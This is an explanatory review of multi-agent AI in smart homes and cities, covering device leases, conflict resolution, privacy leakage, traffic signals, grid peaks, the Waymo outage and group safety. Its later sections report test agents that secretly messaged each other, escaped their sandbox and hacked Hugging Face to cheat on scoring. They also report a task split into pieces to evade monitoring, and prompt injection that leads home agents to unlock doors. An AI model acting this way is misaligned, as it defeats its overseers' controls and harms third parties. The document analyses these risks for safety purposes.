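In all five runs of the second demonstration, a scheduled evening routine tried to dim the same lights, and the lead agent refused because the person's request took precedence. In the third, a manager restarted after a crash and sent an old command with an old lease. The system rejected all five outdated commands and all five invalid leases, and didn't reject any valid ones.

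The third result is the most convincing, because ordinary software makes these checks by comparing a few stored values. The second depends on a language model's judgment, and five runs are weak evidence that it is reliable. A system that settled only 55% of such conflicts correctly would still get five out of five about 5% of the time. The person also never mentioned the lights. The lead agent chose the lighting and then treated that choice as the person's explicit wish, so an agent's guess could override a routine that someone had set up on purpose.

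Zhan and colleagues didn't test one agent working alone, so their demonstrations don't show that four agents are better than one. They argue that an agent on the hub couldn't replace the phone manager, since the hub lacks the phone's apps, camera and sensors. But the hub could operate the phone remotely, so a separate phone agent is mainly useful if the connection is unreliable or the phone's contents should stay on the phone.

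Only the lead agent can issue leases, so if it crashes, the managers can't change anything once their current leases run out. The test home had only about ten devices, and nobody has tried the system in a larger one.

### Deciding which agent wins

HearthNet controls who may operate a device, but it leaves conflicts to the lead agent's judgment. Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues (2026), in *S5-SHB Agent*, give each agent a priority instead. Safety has 1.0, health 0.9, security 0.8, privacy 0.7, energy 0.6, climate 0.5 and maintenance 0.4. When agents send different commands to the same device, the system tries four methods in order:

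1. If one of the commands comes from the safety agent, it wins.
2. Otherwise, a language model chooses, based on the sensor readings, the residents' preferences and the priorities.
3. If that fails, the system gives each agent a score of 0.6 × its track record + 0.4 × its priority. The track record is higher for agents whose past commands were usually accepted and rarely caused conflicts.
4. If that fails too, the agent with the highest priority wins.

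Apart from the safety rule, the priorities alone therefore settle a conflict only as a last resort. Even in the third step, a climate agent with a perfect record scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and would beat a security agent with a record of 0.7, which scores 0.42 + 0.32 = 0.74.

Residents can adjust the balance between comfort and energy use and between security and privacy, but nobody can change nine locked safety settings. The locked settings prevent a preference for a warm room from outweighing a gas leak, but they also mean that a safety agent with a faulty sensor wins every conflict. Simple emergency rules for smoke and gas run on the devices themselves, so they still work when the language models are unavailable.

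In one set of simulated tests, the system accepted all 3,916 of the agents' decisions. This shows that the commands passed its checks, but not that the decisions were good. The system also gives every agent permission to operate every device and relies on written instructions to keep each agent to its own job, which is less strict than HearthNet's leases.

### Finding conflicts before they happen

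Conflicts can arise without two commands to the same device. Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, give the example of a robot vacuum that sets off the motion sensor in the entrance hall. One rule counts the movement as someone being home, and another then unlocks the front door. Each rule is sensible, but together they unlock an empty home. In another example, a heater warms a room until a window opens automatically, and the cold air then turns the heater on again.

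SHACR looks for conflicts among a home's automation rules before the rules come into use. It builds a map of the devices and their physical effects, such as a heater warming its room. A language model uses the map to find conflicts, explain them and suggest repairs. No repair takes effect until the user approves it.

Marghalani and colleagues tested this on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments, where 88 of the rules were part of a conflict. The same language model did the checking in each case:

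| What the model received | Conflicting rules found (of 88) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the rules | 42 | 14 |
| The map | 70 | 20 |
| The map and seven worked examples | 79 | 0 |

The system would probably do worse elsewhere than the last row shows, as Marghalani and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose some of the examples to correct the false alarms in this test. Conflicts like the one between the heater and the window were the hardest to find. Without the examples, the system missed 15 of the 31 conflicts caused by changes in temperature, air or light.

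After a repair, the software checks only whether the two rules still send contradictory commands to a shared device. The heater and window are different devices, so it could report their conflict as solved when the loop was still there.

### One window and three agents

A bedroom has a motorised window. An air-quality agent would open it because the air is stale, while a heating agent would keep it shut because the heater is on. A security agent finds that the home is empty. Nobody has tested these systems on this case, but their rules show roughly what would happen.

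The S5-SHB system ranks its agents by priority but has no air-quality agent, so a designer would have to decide what priority to give one. If air quality counts as health, its priority of 0.9 is higher than security's 0.8, and a window opens in an empty home. If it counts as climate, at 0.5, security has the higher priority and the window stays shut. The ranking doesn't account for stale air being harmless in an empty room, although the language model in the second step could. In a gas leak, the safety agent would take priority and might be right to open the window even with nobody home.

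The conflict may also go unnoticed. If the heating agent turns up the heater instead of asking to shut the window, the agents' commands go to different devices. The window then opens while the heater runs, unless something like SHACR has found the problem in advance.

**With a time-limited permission.** Suppose the resident is still at home when the air-quality agent first asks:

1. At 8:00, the lead agent grants a lease to open the window, valid until 8:05 and based on version 41 of the record.
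2. At 8:02, the resident leaves, and the librarian records this in version 42.
3. At 8:03, a delayed command from the air-quality agent reaches the window. The software refuses it because version 41 is out of date, although the lease has two minutes left.
4. The air-quality agent asks again. The lead agent now knows that nobody is home and can refuse.

The version check matters more here than the time limit, because the time limit alone would have let the window open. A lease also limits only when an agent can send a command, so a window opened at 8:01 would have stayed open after 8:05 until an agent got a new lease to shut it. A designer should therefore add a rule that shuts the window when the last person leaves.

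The system could ask the resident what to do, explaining that the bedroom is stuffy but that opening the window would leave it open while everyone is out. The resident would probably choose to air the room later. The system needs a safe default if nobody answers, which here is to keep the window shut.

People will soon ignore an agent that asks too many questions. In *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026) built a system that first checks the state of the home and asks the user only if the request is still unclear. It completed 71.43% of tasks without unnecessary questions, compared with 42.86% for an earlier system. These figures are five-sevenths and three-sevenths, so they may come from only a few tasks. In a larger test, the system rejected 87% of impossible commands, such as turning on an oven the home didn't have.

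Asking a resident once about the rule is usually better than asking every time the problem occurs. For example, the resident could approve a condition that the air-quality agent may open the window only when someone is home. SHACR proposes this kind of repair.

### What combined data can reveal

To handle the window safely, the agents had to share the fact that nobody was home, which would also be useful to a burglar. Pooled reasoning can reveal more than any agent's data does alone. Suppose the agents in a home know the following:

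| Source | What it shows | What it might mean alone |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | Only one bedroom is warm at night | The household is saving energy |
| Calendar | A daughter has moved her visit to Friday | An ordinary change of plan |
| Medicine dispenser | Someone has missed three doses | The person is away |

Together, these facts suggest that a frail person is alone until Friday. A care agent could use this to call the daughter, and a thief could use it to choose a target.

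Such inferences don't need medical equipment. *Detecting changes in health and daily activities using environmental and electricity sensors* used the kind of temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and electricity sensors that many housing providers already install. *Using Indoor Movement Complexity in Smart Homes to Detect Frailty* looked for frailty in how older people move around their homes.

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested how easily an outsider could combine harmless answers from several agents. In their example, one agent knows customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. Together, the answers show that a man with no diagnosed heart condition is monitoring his heart. The researchers gave the attacking agent a correct plan for what to ask, so the results are closer to a worst case than to a typical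 attack.

Agents blocked as few as 31% of sensitive questions when they reasoned about each one without considering who was asking or why. Agents that considered what the questioner might be trying to learn blocked 89% to 97%, but also refused more harmless requests. In a third method, agents compared the questions they had each received and the answers they had given, and any agent could veto an answer. This method blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive questions and refused fewer harmless requests than the second. In a home, the care and heating agents could compare questions and answers this way without giving each other full access to their data.

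Limiting what each agent may reveal isn't enough to protect a household's privacy. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows mathematically that when agents pass results along a chain, the whole system can reveal much more than the limit on each agent suggests. For example, one agent may report that the number of people at home hasn't changed since yesterday, and another that one person was home yesterday. Together, the reports show that someone is home alone today, which neither shows by itself.

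An agent can also give away a secret without stating it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had assistants answer routine messages for users whose records contained a private fact, such as an illness, a religion or money trouble. A second model read each reply and guessed the fact. When told to protect privacy, three of the five assistants stated the fact in fewer than 1% of cases, but the second model could infer it in 16% to 25%. A case counted if the second model guessed the fact within three tries from any of five replies, so a single reply would reveal it less often.

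In one example, an assistant booking a hotel for someone with diabetes asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. It could have asked only whether the room had a fridge. Similarly, a care agent can ask the heating agent for a bedroom at 22°C without explaining why.

### People who never agreed

Data that a resident agrees to share may also describe guests, children, carers and cleaners. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), a language model used people's phone data to guess at their illnesses, doctors and medicines, sometimes wrongly. It also made guesses about people around the phone's owner, such as a child in elementary school.

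Researchers call someone a "bystander" if a device collects their data but they don't own the device or have real control over it. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) notes that domestic workers often can't influence whether an employer uses such devices. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) reports that privacy policies that mention bystanders usually make the device's owner responsible for them but give almost no practical guidance.

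SHACR's approval step doesn't solve this, because the person who approves a change may not be the person it affects. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) recommends a consent-based guest mode and a way for bystanders to object or ask for their data to be deleted. A guest mode could, for example, turn off indoor cameras and stop the agents from keeping a record of who visited.

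Children are harder to provide for, because they live in the home but their parents usually control the system. The teenagers Wen and colleagues interviewed wanted a say in what agents told their parents about their safety. The researchers propose that each agent keep a separate memory, ask for consent during the conversation and share only selected information. A teenager could then talk to an agent about bullying without the household manager finding out. Someone would still have to decide which dangers are serious enough to tell a parent about without the teenager's consent.

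### Hostile messages

An email, a web page or a calendar invitation can contain text that a language model mistakes for an instruction from its user. In a home, the model might then unlock a door or turn off an alarm. Splitting the work between agents helps only if the agent that reads outside messages can't operate sensitive devices.

Leases offer some protection because a misled manager can't go beyond what its lease allows. But if the message misleads the lead agent, the lead can issue a valid lease for a harmful action, and the device will accept it. For locks and alarms, it would be safer for a person to confirm the action on a separate screen that the agents can't control. Zhan and colleagues assumed that agents might crash but never act maliciously, so their results don't show how well HearthNet would resist an attack. Bad messages can also spread from one agent to others in any other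 group.

### Keeping data and control in the home

Processing data locally reduces the number of outsiders who see it. HearthNet runs its agents on computers in the home, but they use language models on outside companies' servers, so some household information still leaves the home. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) describes HomeLLaMA, which runs a small model in the home and removes sensitive details before it queries a larger one. Local processing doesn't hide a home's wireless traffic, and *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2026) examines how the pattern of that traffic, even when encrypted, can reveal when people work, sleep or have guests.

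Agents can also share conclusions instead of raw data. The heating agent needs a signal showing whether anyone is home, but not their identity or the camera footage. *Personal Data Protection in Smart Home Activity Monitoring for Digital Health* (2025) applies the same idea to organisations that monitor patients at home. The university that studies the sensor data doesn't learn the patient's name, and the technicians who visit the home know the name and address but don't see the data. This protection weakens if the two organisations combine their records.

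Residents need a way to overrule the agents without relying on the hub, the internet or a language model, such as a handle on the motorised window and a switch on the heater. The agents also have to respect manual changes. If a resident shuts the window by hand and the shared record shows only that it is closed, the air-quality agent may open it again. The record should show that a person closed it, and the agents should leave it shut until that person changes their mind or there is an emergency.

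## Linking agents across a city

One hub can control a whole home if the family wants it to, but hardly any city could let one agent control everything. The usual reasons are delay, the amount of local data, the risk that one failure stops everything, and the number of owners, which is the hardest to overcome.

*SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) used versions of the first three arguments to support controlling traffic signals locally. Many systems of the time worked from average traffic flows and took minutes to change the signals' timing, which is too slow for a queue that forms in seconds. A central computer can also become overloaded, and its failure affects every junction. Better hardware has weakened these arguments. Each detector in the trial sent a summary once a second, so a city with 1,000 junctions and 12 detectors at each would produce 12,000 summaries a second, which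 one modern computer can handle. A backup computer makes a central failure less likely, but it doesn't help if the links to the junctions fail.

Many different parties own and run a city's systems, and faster computers don't change that. Florida's transportation department, for example, owns 8,969 traffic signals but operates only 360 of them, according to figures from the US National Academies. A city also has electricity companies, bus operators, private car fleets and thousands of households, and usually nobody has authority over them all.

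One agent can still solve a city problem if the answer changes slowly, the data fit in one place, and somebody has authority over everyone who must comply. Examples include choosing which junctions get new signals, sending one company's taxis to passengers, and closing the streets around a fire. Central control can also work for signals that respond to traffic. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that fairly centralised systems, such as SCOOT and SCATS, have worked in many places.

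### Traffic signals that plan with their neighbours

Surtrac, the system that Smith and colleagues built, began controlling signals in Pittsburgh in 2012. Each junction has its own agent, which runs on a small computer in the signal cabinet and repeats these steps as often as once a second:

1. It groups approaching vehicles into clusters, such as a queue at a red light or a line of cars travelling together.
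2. It looks for the order of clusters that causes the least total delay, and sets the green lights to match.
3. It predicts how many vehicles will leave along each road and when, based on its schedule and the share of vehicles that recently turned each way.
4. It sends these predictions to the next junctions, which add them to what their own detectors report.

Suppose ten cars on the main road need 20 seconds to cross, and one car on a side road needs five. Letting the ten go first causes 20 seconds of waiting in total, while letting the single car go first causes 50, five for each of the ten cars. So the agent at the junction lets the ten through first. If six in ten cars have recently gone straight on, it tells the agent at the next junction to expect six.

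The search is fast because the agent keeps only the best way of clearing each combination of clusters. If *n* is the number of phases (sets of movements that get a green light together) and *Jᵢ* is the number of clusters on approach *i*, it needs at most

*n*² × ∏ (*Jᵢ* + 1)

steps. With two phases and ten clusters on each of two approaches, that is 4 × 11 × 11 = 484 steps, although the clusters could cross in 184,756 different orders.

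Each junction sends messages only to its direct neighbours, but each prediction reflects what the sender heard from its own neighbours, so information travels further. The design resembles partial global planning, and Smith and colleagues cite a later version of that method as an influence.

Each agent plans as if its neighbours will keep to their schedules. When they don't, two junctions can keep changing their plans in response to each other, or a short road can fill up and block the junction behind it. Surtrac has extra procedures for both problems, such as changing the lights sooner if a road is about to fill up. The ordinary signal controller still enforces safety limits on the agent's plans, such as minimum and maximum green times.

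### What the trials measured

The first trial covered nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighbourhood, on average 382 feet apart. Before Surtrac, eight of them followed coordinated timing plans in rush hours and reacted to waiting vehicles at other times, while the ninth had its own fixed plan. The researchers drove the 12 busiest routes with a GPS recorder in March 2012 under the old system, and again in June 2012 under Surtrac. Each time, they drove the routes three times in each of four periods of the day, plus once in a Friday rush hour.

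| Period | Reduction in travel time | Reduction in waiting time | Reduction in stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | 30% | 48% | 29% |
| Midday | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Afternoon rush | 23% | 36% | 9% |
| Evening | 18% | 28% | 35% |
| Overall | 26% | 41% | 31% |

In every period except midday, four of the 12 routes got worse on at least one measure. The trial was small, its developers ran it, and it had no comparison group of junctions that kept the old system. Traffic was about 5% heavier in June, which makes the gains more impressive, but other things may have changed between the two months.

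The trial also compared Surtrac with older signals, not with a central system that adapts to traffic. It is therefore good evidence that adaptive signals work better than older ones, but it doesn't show that nine agents manage traffic better than one.

Surtrac later spread to other places. In 2022, Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* described plans to use it at nearly 150 Pittsburgh junctions. The vendor, Miovision (2023), reported 41.3% less delay in a pilot in Peterborough, Ontario. The system there cost about C$46,000 to C$50,000 per junction, according to the US Department of Transportation's *The Cost to Install a Smart Signal System* (2025).

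In a more recent field trial in Oakland County, Michigan, University of Michigan researchers used vehicles' GPS data to improve signal timing on several roads. US DOT's *Pilot Deployment of a GPS Data-Informed Traffic Signal System in Michigan* (2026) reports up to 30% less delay and up to 40% fewer stops. These are the best results, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Many cities reassess their timing plans only every two to five years, so more frequent central planning may provide some of the benefit that people credit to local agents.

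Evaluations can also mix measurements with forecasts. A US DOT (2025) summary of adaptive signals in Colorado Springs gives a saving of 79.3 vehicle-hours a day, but this is a projection for 48 junctions. The summary also gives an annual saving of 33,314 vehicle-hours, which equals 420 days at the daily rate, so the two figures must measure different things or one of them is wrong.

The best method also depends on the street layout. *LightSim* (2026) compared five methods of controlling traffic signals in simulations of six city networks. MaxPressure, which gives green to traffic where the queue is long and the road ahead is clear, did best in Manhattan, London, Mumbai and Sioux Falls. Other methods did best in Shanghai and San Francisco. The average agreement between two cities' rankings was only 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

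### Vehicles that manage a junction

Self-driving cars may be able to replace traffic signals at some junctions. *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated 14 junctions in Colorado Springs with both self-driving and human-driven cars. At some junctions, the self-driving cars learned by trial and error when to enter and when to hold back, which also controlled the human drivers behind them. Ordinary signals controlled the other junctions.

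At one junction, the average waiting time was 98.8% lower than with signals everywhere. This figure doesn't measure how much time drivers saved on whole journeys, because a junction can clear when cars are held up elsewhere. The researchers hadn't yet tested how different journey patterns would affect the results, and nobody has tried the method on these streets.

### When every home picks the cheapest hour

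In both traffic examples, agents respond to different local conditions, but household energy agents may all respond to the same price, which can make their behaviour correlated.

Suppose 100,000 homes each have an agent that heats water for one hour a night, using 3 kW. If every agent picks the cheapest hour, demand in that hour rises by

100,000 × 3 kW = 300 MW.

If the homes spread their heating evenly over six hours, demand rises by only 50 MW. The homes use the same energy in both cases, but the grid needs six times as much extra capacity in the first.

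Every agent in the first case makes a sensible choice. One home contributes only a hundred-thousandth of the peak, so if its agent chose another hour, its user would pay more and the peak would hardly change. Smarter agents don't necessarily help, because if they all predict a peak at two o'clock and choose three instead, the peak moves to three.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) argues that good behaviour by each part of a system doesn't guarantee a good result overall. In one of its scenarios, trading agents in an electricity grid follow each other and make prices unstable, but the scenario isn't based on measurements from a real grid.

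There are several ways to flatten the peak:

- **Staggered starts.** Each agent picks one of the six hours at random. About 16,700 homes then start in each hour, and chance typically changes demand by less than half a megawatt. This needs no messages, but most homes no longer get the cheapest hour, so the electricity company may have to compensate them.
- **Quotas.** The grid operator allows 50 MW of water heating in each hour and gives out places. It can put urgent needs first, but it has to keep a reliable count and refuse requests above the limit. Merely showing agents the total may not be enough, as Heng found with teams that shared a limit on commands.
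- **Changing prices.** The price of an hour rises as more homes book it. Suppose the six hours start at 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and each price rises by one cent for every 20 MW booked. Agents fill the cheaper hours until every hour costs 15 cents, with 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 MW booked.

The peak with changing prices is 100 MW, twice as high as with an even spread. This may still be better for the grid, because the cheapest hours are often those with the most spare capacity. But the price has to change as bookings arrive. If the company publishes new prices once a day and every agent responds, the whole 300 MW may move to another hour.

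### Copies of one model

Identical timers could cause the same peak without any AI. Language models add a risk, because copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In Anthropic's game-building test, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name. In another test, where agents had to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. The agents could message each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

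A third experiment is closer to a city's problems. Agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Asking more often may help one agent get a place first, but when all the agents do it, they overload the system.

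These numbers aren't estimates of what would happen in a city. The agents used the same model and had similar instructions, and Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more because they will have different histories and come from different companies. Choosing the same name is also harmless. But a few companies may supply most of a city's agents, and a price change or power cut reaches many of them at once.

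Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on good practice, though it says this depends on the model and its instructions. A forum would hardly work for a hundred thousand home agents, so a fixed rule would be more practical. For example, each agent could wait a random time after a refusal, and longer after each further refusal, as devices on computer networks have done for decades.

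### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car sometimes sends a remote operator a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests caused a backlog.

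In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline:

- **Noon:** Some signals had gone dark, but the cars had no notable trouble.
- **About 3 pm:** Waymo began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power.
- **About 5 pm:** Requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and cars waited longer at junctions.
- **About 5:55 pm:** Waymo suspended the service. It resumed in most areas the next day.

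Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they couldn't proceed without help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo's filing says that responders had to move two of its cars but doesn't otherwise assess the effect on emergency services.

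SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops. There were 829 cars in the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

The cars drove themselves but all relied on the same group of people for help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. If all 70 were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute, which is plenty if cars need help at different times. But if 829 cars asked at once, the last would wait about six minutes.

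Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended the service earlier. The distinction isn't clear-cut, because the software made the cars wait for an answer. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Freeing them could mean moving certain cars first, which is hard if the company treats every car as a separate problem.

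Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so its cars ask for help less often. This should help in another power cut, but other events can also affect many cars at once. After traffic jams involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July 2026, the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service when several cars couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

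The city can't set the rules for these cars because state agencies regulate them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new rules that require companies to answer emergency responders within 30 seconds and allow local officials to order driverless cars out of an area. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. This lets the city send one instruction to every fleet, but it won't move a car that has lost its connection or is stuck behind another one.

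### Who may see where people go

Officials need some information about private fleets to manage an emergency. In January 2026, Waymo claimed that its data on stops were confidential. It then released the figures for the power cut but kept the claim for other data. At a hearing in March, its representatives still wouldn't say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic.

Passengers have a stronger claim to secrecy than the company does. A record of someone's journeys can reveal where they live, work, worship or see a doctor. Combined with household data, it can also show when a home is empty. But most of the agents and officials who coordinate a city don't need to know who is travelling:

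| Who needs data | What they need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| The next junction | How many vehicles are coming, and when | Number plates and destinations |
| Emergency dispatchers | Where stalled vehicles are now | Earlier journeys and passengers' names |
| Regulators | The number, place and length of stops | Passengers' names |
| The grid operator | Total demand in each area | What each household is doing |

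Surtrac's agents exchange vehicle counts and predicted flows, which fits the first row. But its junctions use cameras, which might also be able to identify people or cars. Officials in the US city of Manchester say their new signal cameras only detect objects and don't recognise faces or read number plates, according to Kurrant's *City Of Manchester Activates Smart Traffic Signals*. Such claims are easier to trust if the cameras delete their video at the junction and outsiders can check this.

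Even traffic counts can identify someone. A count of 500 cars an hour reveals little about any driver, but if one car leaves a quiet street at three every morning, the count may reveal when a particular neighbour goes to work. A city could combine counts from quiet streets, or publish them only after a delay.

### What must work without a connection

A city's agents need a safe way to keep working when they can't reach each other or a central office. If a Surtrac junction loses contact with a neighbour for less than about 20 seconds, it can rely on recent data. After that, it estimates the missing traffic from the flow at its own stop line. If the failure lasts, it can fall back on default lengths for each green light. The junction becomes less efficient, but it keeps running and still uses predictions from its other neighbours.

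Driverless cars need a similar fallback. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile networks, so more remote operators might not have been able to help every car. A car that gets no answer should be able to leave the junction and park out of the way by itself. But Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and a car that goes ahead without one may be more likely to make a dangerous mistake.

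Home agents should store their staggered start times on the device so that the schedule still works if the internet fails. They also need a random delay after a power cut. Otherwise, 100,000 water heaters could switch on as soon as the power returned and add 300 MW to a grid that had only just recovered.

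## Judging whether the group as a whole is safe

Robotaxis that each drive carefully can still block a fire engine together, so someone who has tested every agent still has to test the group. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures of groups into three kinds:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, like two programmers whose changes merge smoothly into a program that doesn't run.
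- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate, like agents with incompatible instructions that lock each other out of a computer.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when they should compete or work separately, like rival sellers that agree to keep prices high.

A group can fail in any of these ways even if each agent in it is safe. Two agents can each serve their own user faithfully and still work against each other because their users want different things. Mistakes that are rare in one agent can also add up across many. If 50 agents handle a job in turn and each has a 1% chance of introducing an error, the chance that the result has no errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Abilities that are harmless in separate agents may also be dangerous in combination.

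Reducing one kind of failure can increase another. Agents that cooperate readily are less likely to get in each other's way but may be more likely to collude.

### What the group can do that no member can

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how some of them found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI concludes that pooling their work and computing power made the agents far more capable than any would have been alone.

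Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 joined the attack. They think the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone.

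Some of this was required cooperation in the strict sense. The agents were trying to learn how the test was scored, and one way was to collect information after an agent had handed in its answer. By then that agent was no longer running, so only the others could use the information. A super agent would have had the same problem. It's less clear how much the rest of the cooperation helped, because the agents hadn't found the general method of cheating they were looking for by the end of the period that Wijk and colleagues studied.

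Anderson's review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, compares this incident with two others. In one, a hacking group used Anthropic's Claude for espionage. The group had Claude split the work into parts that looked harmless, then gave those parts to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring missed their overall purpose. In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing copies of Claude Mythos 5, which used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

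The espionage case shows why testing agents separately isn't enough. An agent that would refuse the whole job may accept every part of it, so a tester also has to give the group a harmful job in pieces. Anderson finds few tests of groups in the safety documents that developers publish with new models. The exceptions are Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5.

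The danger from a group of agents doesn't depend on whether its advantage comes from cooperation or just from extra computation. If 700 agents break into a company, they do the same damage whether or not they needed each other. The source of the advantage does matter for efficiency, and it also matters for choosing a remedy, because cutting the links between agents removes only the part of the danger that comes from cooperation.

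### General ability from many limited agents

People usually imagine artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any task that people routinely do, as a single system. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of many agents that each have limited abilities. Their argument has four steps:

1. Agents have uneven skills, and differences in their tools and instructions make them good at different things.
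2. Using the most capable model for every job is too expensive, so people will keep building cheaper specialists.
3. Shared communication standards let agents find each other and pass on work.
4. With enough specialists connected, the network can handle almost any task by sending it to the right agent or splitting it among several.

Such a system might emerge without a clear starting point. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve many kinds of problems that no member can solve alone. Other signs would be new combinations of agents that quickly produce new abilities, and stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

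Their example is a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a lead agent combines the results. They write that no single agent in the group can do all of this. But that is only because the tools are divided among the agents. Tests by Kim and colleagues showed that one agent with all the tools can sometimes do such work alone.

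The fourth step has the least support. It assumes that connected agents will combine their abilities, but groups of agents in hidden-profile tests often chose wrongly even when they had all the necessary facts between them, and pairs of programming agents did worse than one agent alone. These failures occurred even though the agents could communicate quickly and were copies of one model, which Tomašev and colleagues expect to make coordination easier for software agents than for people.

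The Hugging Face incident is better evidence for the hypothesis, because nobody designed that group. Within days, its members had divided up the work, specialised, and developed conventions for vetoing an action or asking others to wait. But some agents sometimes blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause.

Poor coordination was enough for an attack, where one success can make up for many failures. General ability would require a group to succeed reliably at very different tasks, but these agents all worked on the same kind of problem. The incident therefore shows that a capable group can form by itself, but not that such a group would have general ability.

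The hypothesis also depends on how quickly single models improve. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models couldn't reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so a single system may reach general ability before any patchwork does.

### How a false or hostile message spreads

Suppose an agent believes a false message and is in contact with 20 other agents. If each of them has a 10% chance of believing the message and passing it on, the first agent spreads it to an average of 20 × 0.1 = 2 others. Those two spread it to four more, those four spread it to eight, and the tenth round adds about 1,000 agents.

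Now suppose better checks reduce the chance to 4%. Each case then causes an average of only 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 new ones, and the expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

The spread grows if each case causes more than one new case on average, and dies out if each causes less than one. Reducing the chance from 10% to 6% would slow the spread but not stop it, because each case would still cause 1.2 others. Reducing the number of contacts to eight also works, because with a 10% chance the average is again 0.8.

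A single trial can be misleading. Even when each agent that picks up a message passes it on to two others on average, the message still dies out by luck about 18% of the time. A tester should therefore plant several harmless false statements, such as the wrong room for a meeting, and count how many agents repeat each one.

The calculation assumes that each agent's contacts haven't seen the message before and that agents respond independently. In a small group, the spread slows as the message reaches agents that have already seen it. If the agents are copies of one model, an average success rate of 10% might mean that one message in ten convinces nearly all of them and the other nine convince none, so most trials would look safe.

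A shared message board spreads messages more easily than private contacts do, because it reaches everyone who reads it. If each of 1,200 readers has only a 0.1% chance of being affected, a message produces an average of 1.2 new cases. Messages also stay on the board after the agent that wrote them has stopped. In the Hugging Face incident, 53 agents had posted on the main board within three hours of its first message. After one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's systems, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% in less than a day.

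Some agents gave the others' behaviour as a reason to join. One noted the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, partly because it saw "peers doing it", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Anderson cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade.

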